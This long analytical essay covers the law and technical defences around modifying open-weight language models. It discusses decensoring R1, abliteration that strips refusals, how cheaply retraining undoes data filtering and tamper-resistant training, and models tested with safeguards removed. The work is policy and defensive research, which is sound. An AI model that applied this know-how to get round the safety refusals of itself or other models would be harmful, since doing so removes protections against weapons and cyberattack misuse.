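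An ordinary provider's duties are mostly paperwork. It must keep technical documentation for the authorities, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. A provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. A provider that publishes its weights under a free licence and doesn't charge for them needs only the copyright policy and the summary. None of these duties concerns which requests a model should refuse, so removing R1's political restrictions does not breach them.

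The rules are stricter for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes a model has once its training exceeds 10²⁵ operations. Providers of these models, even those released under a free licence, must test for serious dangers, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

The Act does not specify when a modifier becomes a provider, so the Commission addressed this in its July 2025 guidelines. A modifier becomes the provider of the altered model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's main indicator is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original. The new provider must document only the modification and the data used for it, unless the original model had systemic risk.

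The European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission enforces these rules and will follow its own interpretation.

### How far below the threshold modifiers fall

The guidelines give a formula for estimating the computation used to train a large language model:

*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*

*P* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of training tokens. The formula assumes that a model uses all its weights for each token. DeepSeek-V3, the base of R1, uses only about 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token, so 37 billion is the better value for *P*. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. A third of that is about 1.1 × 10²⁴.

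Perplexity selected 40,000 prompts for R1 1776. If each training example had 2,000 tokens, including the reasoning, and Perplexity trained on the set once, the retraining took 6 × 37 billion × 80 million, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ operations. The table compares this with the operations needed for Microsoft's 460,000 MAI-DS-R1 examples, on the same assumptions.

| | Training text | Operations | How far below a third of V3's total |
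|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 examples | 80 million tokens | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | About 60,000 times |
| 460,000 examples | 920 million tokens | 2.0 × 10²⁰ | About 5,400 times |
| Abliteration | None | None for training | No training to count |

The result would hold even if the assumptions were wrong by a factor of ten. It depends mainly on the amount of text, because the number of weights appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out. Perplexity would have needed about 4.9 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, or some 2.5 billion examples of this length.

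When a modifier can't find out or estimate how much computation trained the original model, the Commission uses a fixed threshold of a third of 10²³ operations for an ordinary model, or a third of 10²⁵ for one with systemic risk. Even the lower threshold is about 1,900 times the Perplexity estimate and about 160 times the Microsoft estimate.

Microsoft used R1 to write its training answers. The Commission counts the compute used to generate private training data only when systemic risk is at issue, and V3 was trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations, so that compute probably doesn't count here. Counting it would make little difference, because generating a token takes roughly a third as many operations as training on it. Even if Microsoft had generated ten answers for each one it kept, the total would still be more than 1,000 times too small to meet the threshold.

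Blends, which combine the weights of existing models, are harder to classify. The Commission includes the computation used to train the original models in the total it uses to assess systemic risk. A hobbyist who averages the weights of several large models on a home computer could therefore formally exceed a threshold without doing any training. Most blends combine variants of the same base model, and the guidelines don't specify whether to count the shared base once or several times. Blends are common enough for this to matter in practice, though many involve small models.

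### What the threshold misses

Computation is a reasonable proxy for new abilities, which usually take a lot of training to add, but a poor one for the removal of refusals. Suppose a model with systemic risk could plan an attack on a power grid but firmly refuses to, and someone abliterates it for a few dollars. The edit uses almost no computation, but it significantly changes the risk, which is the Commission's actual test.

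The Commission's documents differ on such a case. The guidelines call the one-third figure indicative and require a case-by-case assessment. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they exceed a third of the original computation. A hobbyist who read only the FAQ would reasonably conclude that abliteration never triggers duties. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, has since published another set of answers. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, those answers say that obligations can shift with the level of modification and with who has operational control of the resulting system. That leaves more room to treat an edit that takes little compute as significant.

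Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that neither the Act nor the guidelines specify who is responsible for a modification when the modifier isn't the provider. The law firm infers that responsibility stays with the original provider. By this reading, DeepSeek could have to update its documents to cover Perplexity's changes to R1.

The inference is plausible, but it would make the makers of open-weight models responsible for changes they can't see or prevent. Orrick advises makers to protect themselves with contracts that require anyone who modifies a model to report the changes and submit to audits. A company with a few large customers can do that, but DeepSeek can't do it with thousands of anonymous downloaders. A licence that restricted modification would also disqualify a maker from the exemptions for free and open-source models.

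Orrick mentions a possible exception, drawn from the Blue Guide, the Commission's general handbook on product rules. A modifier who markets the altered model under its own name or trademark might count as a provider even without a significant change. This would cover R1 1776, MAI-DS-R1 and the Dolphin models, which all carry new names. But the Commission has said that a modifier becomes a provider only after a significant change, which seems to rule out the exception. Until a court or the AI Office decides, a cautious company would document its changes anyway.

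The Commission's guidelines contain a better argument for holding the maker responsible for systemic risk. The Commission justifies shifting duties to the modifier after a very large modification partly by saying that the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen the new risk. Abliteration is easy to foresee, since instructions have been public since 2024. The same reasoning suggests that the maker of a dangerous open-weight model should assume that people will remove its refusals, and assess its risk without them.

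The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test a model, order a provider to withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. The July 2026 amendment postponed other parts of the Act but, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, rolled back nothing already in force. Providers have until August 2027 to comply for models released before 2 August 2025, including R1 and its two best-known retrained versions.

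### Microsoft's data summary

In December 2025, Microsoft added a data summary to MAI-DS-R1's Hugging Face page. The summary covers only the examples Microsoft used for retraining, not the data DeepSeek used. The Commission would limit a modifier's duties in roughly the same way. Microsoft published the summary even though its retraining was thousands of times below the threshold.

Microsoft's summary never mentions the AI Act, although it looks like the work of a modifier voluntarily taking on European duties. Several of its questions closely follow a Californian law, AB 2013, which required developers of generative AI to publish information about their training data by 1 January 2026, three weeks after the date on the summary. The summary covers three of the disclosures the law requires: whether the data includes material protected by copyright, trademark or patent, whether it includes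 aggregate information about consumers, and when the developer first used it.

AB 2013 also applies to anyone who substantially modifies a generative AI system for public use, and it expressly defines such modification to include fine-tuning. It has no computation threshold. Microsoft was therefore probably meeting a Californian duty, perhaps in a format that would also work in Europe. In this respect, California requires more of a typical retrainer than the EU does.

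The summary also shows how little such a duty can achieve. Asked about copyright, Microsoft says that it follows all required laws, and it gives much the same answer about personal data. It confirms that it used AI-generated text but does not name R1 as the source. It also states in the form that text is "not part of the training data" and lists the examples under "other". Nobody could use this summary to check whether Microsoft's answers about Taiwan are fair.

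### Redistributors, hosts and companies that use the model

A site like Hugging Face does not become a provider by storing other people's models. In the Commission's example, a party that develops a model and uploads it to another party's repository is the provider. Those who redistribute a model, including those who quantize it, probably do not take on a provider's duties either, because quantization normally involves no training and the duties arise when a model first becomes available on the EU market, not when copies are later distributed.

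A hobbyist may also fall outside the Act, because its definition of placing a model on the market requires supply in "the course of a commercial activity", though the supply can be free. This probably excludes a student who posts an abliterated model for fun. Perplexity and Microsoft would find it harder to argue that they are excluded, because free models can promote their paid services. Abliteration, the Palo Alto startup, could not use the open-source exemptions even if it became a provider, because it keeps its weights private and charges for access.

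A company that builds a chatbot on a modified model counts separately as the provider of an AI *system*, and it has duties for that system however little it changed the model. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) describes the transparency rules that took effect on 2 August 2026. Chatbots must tell people they are dealing with AI, and systems that generate text, images, sound or video must mark their output in a form machines can detect. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to add the marks.

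Organisations that use such systems must also label deepfakes and disclose when they publish AI-generated text to inform the public about matters of public interest. On its face, the disclosure duty covers the articles on CopyCop's fake news sites in France and Germany, whichever model wrote them. The duty doesn't depend on proving that anyone decensored Llama, though a covert network run from Moscow is unlikely to comply.

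If a model's maker has clearly excluded the EU from its release, the European Commission treats whoever builds the model into a product for the EU market as the model's provider. That company then takes on the maker's duties in addition to its own, even if it used less than one-third of the model's original training computation to modify it.

Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent. *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (Abreu Advogados, 2026) explains that the July amendment added both bans. They are the closest thing in the Act to a rule against removing a safety restriction, although they cover what a system does, not the editing of its weights.

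### Compensation for harm in the EU

The AI Act punishes breaches but does not compensate victims. The main new law on compensation is the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), which replaces rules from 1985. It makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they were not careless, and it explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 rules still apply to earlier ones.

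Under the directive, a person can claim only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological damage, damaged property, or the loss of data they don't use for work. Purely financial loss, discrimination and breaches of privacy do not trigger liability. Someone who loses savings to a scam written by an uncensored model therefore has no claim under the directive, and neither does a company whose network is hacked. Political slant is even further from the kinds of harm the directive covers.

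In a more likely case, a company builds a companion chatbot on an abliterated model that a hobbyist published for free, and the chatbot gives a suicidal user instructions that the original model would have refused. The company is the chatbot's manufacturer and is liable if the product lacked the safety that the public is entitled to expect. A notice that the chatbot is "uncensored" would not be enough to protect the company, because a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe.

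A hobbyist who modifies an open-weight model and shares it for free would probably not be liable under the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive. The directive exempts free and open-source software that is developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, and posting such software on an open repository does not by itself count as commercial. If a company then builds the software into a product, the company is liable for defects in the software and the original developer is not. The exemption ends if the developer charges for the software, or asks for personal data and uses it for more than improving the software. Open-weight models may not qualify, however, because the directive describes free and open-source software as having openly shared source code and does not mention weights.

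If the modifier acts commercially, liability depends on whether the change was a "substantial modification". Someone who makes one outside the original manufacturer's control, and then puts the product on the market, counts as the manufacturer of the result. Where product safety law sets no threshold of its own, a change is substantial if it meets two conditions:

- It alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee.
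- It creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk.

The one-third rule probably doesn't determine whether a modification is substantial under liability law, because the Commission states that its guidelines do not apply to that law. Even a five-dollar edit could therefore be a substantial modification. Removing safety refusals clearly meets the second condition, at least for a model that reliably refused before. Removing only political restrictions probably does not, since frank answers about Tiananmen create no physical hazard. Microsoft's version of R1 complied with fewer harmful requests than the original, so Microsoft would have a good argument that it reduced the risk.

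Under the first condition, if a maker's risk assessment predicts that people will strip out the refusals, the change was foreseen, and the modifier can argue that it was not substantial. A thorough risk assessment could therefore weaken a victim's claim against the modifier. A court might avoid this result by requiring the maker to have foreseen the particular change, but the text doesn't make that distinction.

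The maker's licence may matter even more, because the directive treats a modification as within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer "authorises or consents to" it. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which gives everyone permission to modify the model. If that counts as authorisation, decensoring R1 would be a modification within DeepSeek's control. DeepSeek could not then defend itself by proving that the defect arose after release, and the modifier would not count as a manufacturer merely for modifying the model.

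Holding a company liable for changes its licence allows would be harsh if it had no idea who was making them. Under the directive's preamble, a manufacturer does not consent to the addition of other components merely by making it technically possible or failing to prohibit it. But that passage concerns components, and an express licence goes further than a failure to prohibit. Courts will have to decide whether permission given to everyone counts as consent under the directive. If it does, makers will have a strong reason to forbid the removal of safety restrictions, even if they never intend to sue anyone.

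A commercial modifier can escape liability by proving that the defect lies in a part of the product that the modification did not affect. This test is workable for a car with new brakes but poorly suited to a neural network, because an edit meant to remove refusals can also make the model less truthful or change its investment advice, as earlier experiments showed. The modifier would have to show that a harmful answer was unrelated to an edit spread across the model's layers.

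A court can help victims with technical evidence by ordering a company to disclose what it knows. The court must also presume a defect, or its link to the damage, if the claimant shows that it is likely but proving it would be excessively difficult. If several companies are liable for the same harm, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them. No contract can limit that right, so the disclaimer of liability in a standard software licence does not bind an injured user.

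When the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also claim from the importer or the manufacturer's representative in the EU. Commercial redistributors are liable only if they fail, within a month of a victim's request, to identify either a responsible company in the EU or their own supplier. The same rule applies to a hosting site only if consumers can buy from traders there and would reasonably believe that the site, or someone under its control, was supplying the product. Free downloads from a named user's account are unlikely to meet that test.

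### Mostly negligence in the United States

The two best-known American state laws on advanced AI target large developers and hardly affect those who modify existing models. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Training V3 took about a thirtieth of that. Covered developers must publish information about their models, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

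SB 53 adds the computation used for later fine-tuning to that of the original model. This stops a developer from avoiding the law's threshold of 10²⁶ operations by dividing one large project into smaller ones. But it is unclear whether an outsider who slightly retrains a model already above the threshold has "trained" a frontier model. A small company in that position would face only the lighter duties.

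New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and effective 1 January 2027, also focuses on large developers of frontier models. It requires them to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Neither law gives a victim a new right to sue the person who abliterated a model.

The AI LEAD Act, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products under federal law and let people sue developers for unsafe design or inadequate warnings. A company that deploys a system would take on the developer's liability if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it, which is similar to the European approach. The bill lapses if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

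Without such a law, most victims would have to rely on state negligence law. They must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of reasonable care, breached it, and caused their harm by doing so. If a criminal used the model, the maker will argue that the crime was an independent act that breaks the link between the release and the damage. The victim's best reply is that the crime was foreseeable, particularly if the maker's own tests had shown what the model could do without its refusals.

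The modifier is closer to the harm than the original developer but may have a better defence on causation. Irregular found that the official GLM-5.3 refused none of its 13 simulated attacks. If a hacker used an abliterated copy, the victim would struggle to prove that the original would not have helped just as much. This defence fails if the model reliably refused before the edit, so modifying a well-protected model carries more legal risk than modifying a permissive one.

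A business that sells access to the altered model is probably the easiest to hold liable, because it can monitor its customers and a court could expect it to notice obvious abuse. Hosting sites can invoke Section 230, a federal law that protects websites from liability for most material that users post, though whether a file of weights counts as such material is uncertain. A person who uses the model to commit fraud or break into a computer is responsible whether or not the model had its restrictions removed.

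### Offering a modified model in China

China's 2023 Interim Measures are much clearer about who is responsible for a public service. They place duties on any organisation or individual that uses generative AI to offer services to the public in mainland China, including through an API, and give that provider the responsibility of a producer of online content. A company in Shanghai that offered R1 1776 to the public would therefore be responsible for what the model wrote about Tiananmen much as if it had published the text itself, even though Perplexity did the retraining.

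The provider must use data and underlying models from lawful sources. If it discovers illegal content, the provider must stop generating and remove that content, retrain or otherwise correct the model, and report the matter to the authorities. If the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, it also needs a security assessment, and the provider must register its algorithm. The authorities can order corrections and suspend the service.

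In a 2024 technical document, China's cybersecurity standards committee tells providers to build a test set of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and to check that it refuses at least 95% of them. A second set of at least 500 questions tests for excessive caution, and the model should refuse no more than 5% of those. R1 1776 answers nearly all questions on the topics that R1 blocks, so it would almost certainly fail the first test. A company could in theory restore the restrictions with filters on its servers, but it would then gain little from choosing a decensored model.

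The measures do not apply to companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A Chinese laboratory could therefore experiment with an uncensored model internally without breaching them, though other Chinese laws would still apply. It is less clear whether the measures cover someone who only uploads modified weights, because they regulate services and a file is not obviously a service. Perplexity, which published R1 1776 in the United States, is not bound by the measures unless it offers the model to people in mainland China.

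### What the licences permit

A licence is the maker's most direct legal means of controlling what others do with its model, but several makers have chosen licences that impose few restrictions. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change, sell and republish the model if they keep the copyright notice, so Perplexity and Microsoft needed no further permission to undo its political training. Alibaba's Qwen3 models and Mistral's Small 24B were released under the Apache 2.0 licence, which also permits modification but requires people who redistribute altered files to state that they changed them. It grants no right to use the maker's trademarks except to describe where the model came from.

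Meta's Llama licence is more restrictive. Its acceptable use policy prohibits harmful uses such as disinformation, and the policy for Llama 3.2 also forbids users to intentionally remove safety measures or help others do so. Abliterating that model to remove its safety refusals therefore breaches the licence, even if the modifier never uses the result to hurt anyone. If someone breaks the terms, Meta can end their licence, and they must then delete the model.

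GLM-5.3's licence is much closer to the MIT licence. Blanco explains that it explicitly allows fine-tuning and derivative works, and adds only one condition. A company must pass a security review by Z.ai if it sells access to the model as a service and, together with its affiliates, has revenue above $10 billion over any twelve consecutive months. This could apply to Amazon or Microsoft, but does not affect a startup like Abliteration. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash has a plain MIT licence.

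That condition may prevent the licence from counting as free and open-source in the EU. The Commission excludes licences that require extra permission above a certain number of users, and a revenue threshold looks similar. Z.ai could argue that its review is a proportionate, safety-oriented limit on use, which the Commission permits, but the review depends on a company's size rather than on what it does with the model, and Z.ai alone decides what the review involves. If the condition disqualifies the licence, Z.ai must provide the full set of documents for GLM-5.3 and appoint a representative in the EU.

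Makers do not seem to have enforced any of these terms in court against someone who decensored a model. Under the MIT and Apache licences, they would usually have no grounds to. Meta would have grounds, but altered Llama models are common, and many have stayed online for years. Meta may have made private takedown requests that went unnoticed, but it evidently hasn't enforced its terms systematically.

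A maker has good reasons to hesitate before enforcing its licence against a modifier. These licences rest largely on copyright, and it is uncertain whether copyright protects weights, because a training program produces them rather than a human author. Without copyright, a maker would have to rely on contract law, and a person who downloaded a quantized copy from a stranger may never have agreed to the contract. Many modifiers are also anonymous and have no money to pay damages.

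The CopyCop network shows the limits of even a strict licence. If Recorded Future is right that the network uses an uncensored Llama 3 to write propaganda, it is breaking Meta's ban on disinformation. Meta could terminate the licence, but it has no technical way to switch off a model that runs on the network's own servers.

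## What makers can do before release

A maker can't switch off a model that someone has already downloaded, so its best chance to limit misuse comes before release. It can leave dangerous knowledge out of the training data, train the model to resist modification, test what the model could do without its refusals, or delay releasing the weights. Leaving the knowledge out has lasted longest in tests, because a modifier then has to teach the model something new. With the right text, however, that can cost less than $100 in computing. A government could use the same method to make political censorship harder to undo.

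In the November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) judged that techniques for reducing the risks of open-weight models "remain immature". Makers had tried to make finished models unlearn dangerous subjects, but training on fewer than 100 examples could reverse this. Filtering the pre-training data looked more robust. The full report of February 2026 was no more optimistic, warning that makers can't recall open weights and that people can remove the safeguards more easily and use the models unmonitored. Researchers have since found a promising way to strengthen filtering, but have also shown that a modifier can reverse the effects of ordinary filtering with few resources.

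### Filtering the training data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text without material relevant to biological weapons. Their software searched every document for terms such as "pathogen". About 92% of the documents contained too few of these terms to be flagged, and the strictest filter discarded the rest. In a milder version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the last phase of training and restored the harmless ones. The classifier used less than 1% as much computation as training.

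O'Brien and colleagues tested what the models had learned with a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always picking the longest of the four answers gets 46% of these questions right, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version that never showed the options together, and on that version the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not lower the models' scores on unrelated subjects.

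The researchers then trained the filtered models on up to 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with safeguards added after pre-training. Retraining on unrelated text quickly disabled the added safeguards, but it taught the filtered models nothing about the missing subject.

Filtering fails when the user supplies the missing knowledge. The filtered models did well on 1,000 new questions when each came with a scientific abstract that contained the answer. A second safeguard, which scrambles a model's internal activity on dangerous subjects, prevented this. But no combination of safeguards withstood both retraining and supplied text at once. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right text could also read it without the model's help.

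Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that filtering works better against complex abilities, such as helping to develop weapons, than against simple behaviour, such as writing offensive text.

Filtering looks less durable when judged by the cost of undoing it. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that the computing for one of the retraining runs in *Deep Ignorance* costs about $50. This figure doesn't cover obtaining suitable text or learning how to train a model, which are probably the real obstacles.

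Retraining a larger model would cost more, but not prohibitively more. GLM-5.3 uses 40 billion weights for each token. Training it on 305 million tokens would take about 7 × 10¹⁹ operations by the formula in the EU guidelines, or very roughly $250 at the prices Maiwald and colleagues use. A model this large might need more text to learn the same material, and it certainly needs more chips at once.

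Maiwald and colleagues also ran their own experiment, on models that process protein sequences instead of language. They left viral proteins out of the training data and compared models with 8 million to 3 billion weights. The filter had more effect on larger models. As the models grew, the filtered ones improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, but 99% as much for other proteins. Retraining on the removed sequences restored nearly all of the lost performance and cost at most $79, even for the largest model.

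### Suppressing a subject during training

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went beyond filtering by using some of the removed text to make the model worse at predicting it. They chose medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and removed the most medical fifth of the training text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step on the most strongly medical documents with the training objective reversed. They then measured how much additional medical text each model needed to predict such text as well as a model trained on the unfiltered data.

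They compared this with plain filtering of whole documents, with the method in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), which hides individual words and keeps the rest of the document, and with unlearning. They applied unlearning after training by disrupting the model's internal activity on medical text. The table shows how many million tokens of medical text undid each measure.

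| Weights in the model | Document filtering | Token filtering | Unlearning after training | Suppression during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

Retraining the largest model took about 20 times as much compute after suppression as after filtering alone. Suppression caused almost no loss on general text and some loss in biology. The trend with model size is the most encouraging part of the result. But the 2.09 million tokens used for retraining are only about 0.01% of the model's original training text, and one high-end chip would process them in less than a minute.

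That figure probably understates the protection, because a model can get better at predicting medical articles partly by learning their style. After about eight times as much retraining, the suppressed model still did worse on medical questions than the filtered one, but it had no advantage over token filtering. Nobody has yet shown that suppression works in a model large enough to be dangerous.

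All of these methods also take knowledge away from doctors, biologists and other legitimate users. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* offers a partial remedy. Most of the effect of filtering appears early in training, so a maker could teach a filtered model the missing material at reasonable cost and keep that version for trusted users. The paper describes this step as still quite expensive for an adversary, which is hard to reconcile with the estimates by Maiwald and colleagues unless the adversary lacks the data.

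### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Dangerous knowledge is harder to remove when it overlaps with a skill the maker wants to sell. Moonshot faced this problem with Kimi K3.1 Pro, introduced in October 2026. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) summarises the company's account, in which the model's ability to exploit software flaws rose steadily as post-training grew. Moonshot traced the rise to security material in its general training text and to security tasks among the model's practice exercises. It removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

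Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the finished program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the scores.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
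| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but prevented only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. Exploiting a flaw presumably takes much of the same skill as understanding and repairing complicated software, and Moonshot had good commercial reasons to keep that skill.

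AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) quotes the company as aiming to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". By its own figures, Moonshot succeeded. Without the removal, K3.1 Pro would have overtaken DeepSeek's open model, and Moonshot says the released version is also behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. But this kind of limit rises whenever a competitor releases something better, so it allowed Moonshot to publish a model that solves more than twice as many of these cyber tasks as K3.

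The comparison also doesn't show how long the reduction will last. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more post-training, so whatever K3 learned about security in pre-training is probably still there. The models in *Deep Ignorance*, by contrast, were never trained on most of the knowledge they lacked. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirms that the weights are on Hugging Face, so outsiders can now measure how much retraining it would take to restore the missing 9.5 points.

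Removing a model's hacking ability also makes it less useful to defenders. Axios reported that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in after guardrails on leading American models blocked its requests. A model with no knowledge of attacks would have been of little use in that investigation.

### Training a model to resist modification

Makers can also try to protect a model that does have dangerous knowledge. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, surveyed 15 methods designed to make harmful retraining fail. Most of them try to keep the model from learning harmful behaviour, for instance by turning its internal activity on harmful text into noise so that training has little usable information. The others try to make the model useless if a modifier removes its refusals.

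Several of the methods rehearse the attack during training. In simplified form, the maker trains the model to lower

*A*(θ) + λ*R*(θ′)

Here θ is the model's weights, and θ′ is those weights after a short simulated attack. *A* is the usual score for being safe and useful, where lower is better. *R* is a penalty on the attacked model, and λ sets how much it counts. If the maker wants the refusals to survive an attack, *R* is high when the attacked model gives harmful answers. If the maker wants an attack to break the model, *R* is high when the attacked model still works well on ordinary tasks.

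The weakness is that the simulation covers one attack of limited length. The maker has to finalise the defence before release, while the modifier sees the finished weights and can choose how long to train. Simulating longer attacks doesn't solve this, because the modifier can always train for longer.

Defences against abliteration have a narrower purpose. In 2025, Harethah Abu Shairah and colleagues trained small Llama and Qwen models to discuss a harmful request at some length before declining it, so that the refusal would be spread over the whole answer and no single internal pattern would control it. Abliteration reduced these models' refusal rates by at most about 10 percentage points, compared with 70 to 80 for ordinary models. This defence would stop a hobbyist who relies on a standard tool, but it gives no obvious protection against someone who retrains the model.

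Later attempts to defeat tamper-resistant training have mostly succeeded. In tests by Zloczower and colleagues, all 72 runs on defended models produced a model more harmful than the maker would have released, though some of these models also lost general ability.

These defences may still be worth having if they take few resources and don't make the model worse, since they raise the effort and skill that a modifier needs. But a maker shouldn't rely on them to justify releasing a model that would be dangerous without its refusals.

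### Testing a model without its refusals

A maker can instead assume that modifiers will remove every safeguard, and test what the model could then do. OpenAI did this before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Its researchers trained the model not to refuse requests, then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it search the web. For hacking, they trained it on contests in which players break into deliberately vulnerable systems.

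The retrained model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "high" risk level in both fields. In biology, it did at most slightly better than existing open models. OpenAI cited these results as part of its reason for releasing the weights.

The test improves on one that only removes refusals because it also includes new training and outside information, both of which real modifiers can add. Web access matters especially for filtered models, which can use dangerous text they find even if they never learned it. The result still depends on how hard the testers try. A modifier with better methods, or the same modifier a year later, may get more out of the same weights.

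In a joint British and American assessment before Moonshot published the weights, Kimi K3 did not refuse to attempt attacks. But according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, it failed all 41 tasks that required it to take control of the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, while the strongest comparison models succeeded in 20 on average. The testers had switched off the safeguards of the American closed models, so the test compared the models' abilities. K3 was limited by a lack of skill, which abliteration can't fix.

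Further training can make a model much better at exploiting security flaws. Moonshot's own post-training raised the score on its exploit test from 33.3% to 90.5% before the company removed the security material. Few modifiers could train a model on that scale, but another AI company or a government could. A maker therefore has to decide which modifiers it is worried about before it can call a model safe to release.

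### Holding back the weights

Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the controls. Customers could already use the model on the company's servers, and selected security partners had access in controlled environments. Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects for flaws. It said its models had already found more than 2,400, over 1,000 of them serious.

A delay helps only if people use the time. Z.ai's partners could look for flaws straight away, but two weeks was very little time for software companies to write fixes and for their customers to install them. The delay did not lead to strong refusals either, since the official version later attempted every simulated attack Irregular gave it.

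*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai with OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models. The two companies can keep that requirement for as long as they offer the models. Z.ai acknowledged that it would lose control over use and modification once its model's weights were public.

Moonshot's policy of staying behind the closed models could give defenders more time than Z.ai's delay. If closed models with the same abilities have been available for at least three months, defenders have had that long to find and fix the flaws that attackers could exploit with an open model. This works only for defenders who can access the closed models and whose requests those models don't refuse.

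### How the same methods can protect censorship

These methods can suppress harmless subjects as well as dangerous ones. Glarou and Jaggi chose medicine as the subject to suppress, and a maker could choose Tibet instead. Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue in the position paper *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* that methods for aligning AI serve whatever values the person using them selects. They regard filtering as the deepest form of control, because a model can't produce information it never learned unless someone teaches it later or supplies it in the prompt. They want researchers to take the misuse of this work seriously, not to stop doing it.

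Chinese companies filter their training text. Ball and Hackemann cite a 2024 *Financial Times* article in which removing "problematic" information is the first step in censoring a model, and they also describe a collection of approved training text from the *People's Daily*. But the filtering seems to have been far from complete, since R1-0528 turned out to contain most of the facts it left out of its answers.

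Abliterating a thoroughly filtered model would stop it from refusing questions about Tiananmen, but would not add the missing history. The modifier would have to supply that, perhaps with a lot of training data. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood training on up to 305 million tokens, nearly four times the estimated size of Perplexity's training set for R1 1776. The models and subjects are too different for a close comparison, but filtering would clearly make a project like Perplexity's harder.

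The modifier would at least have plenty of material on famous events. Uncensored accounts of the 1989 Tiananmen massacre are easy to find outside China, though there may be none of a local protest that censors quickly erased. Text that would help someone build a biological weapon, by contrast, is specialised, and its owners can restrict access to it.

Filtering may work better for a censor than for a maker worried about weapons. Someone who wants to build a weapon knows what information is missing and can look for it, so a filter may only delay them. A student who asks a model about Chinese history may not know that anything is missing, and would then have no reason to look elsewhere or paste in another account. Filtering could therefore keep most ordinary users uninformed for years.

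It is less clear whether a maker can instill a false account as durably as it can keep information out. O'Brien and colleagues added documents with deliberately false biology to the training text and found no convincing improvement over filtering alone. They suspect the documents didn't produce a coherent belief because an AI model had altered each one separately. Official history is more consistent, with thousands of documents repeating the same version of events, so this result offers little reassurance that propaganda would also fail.

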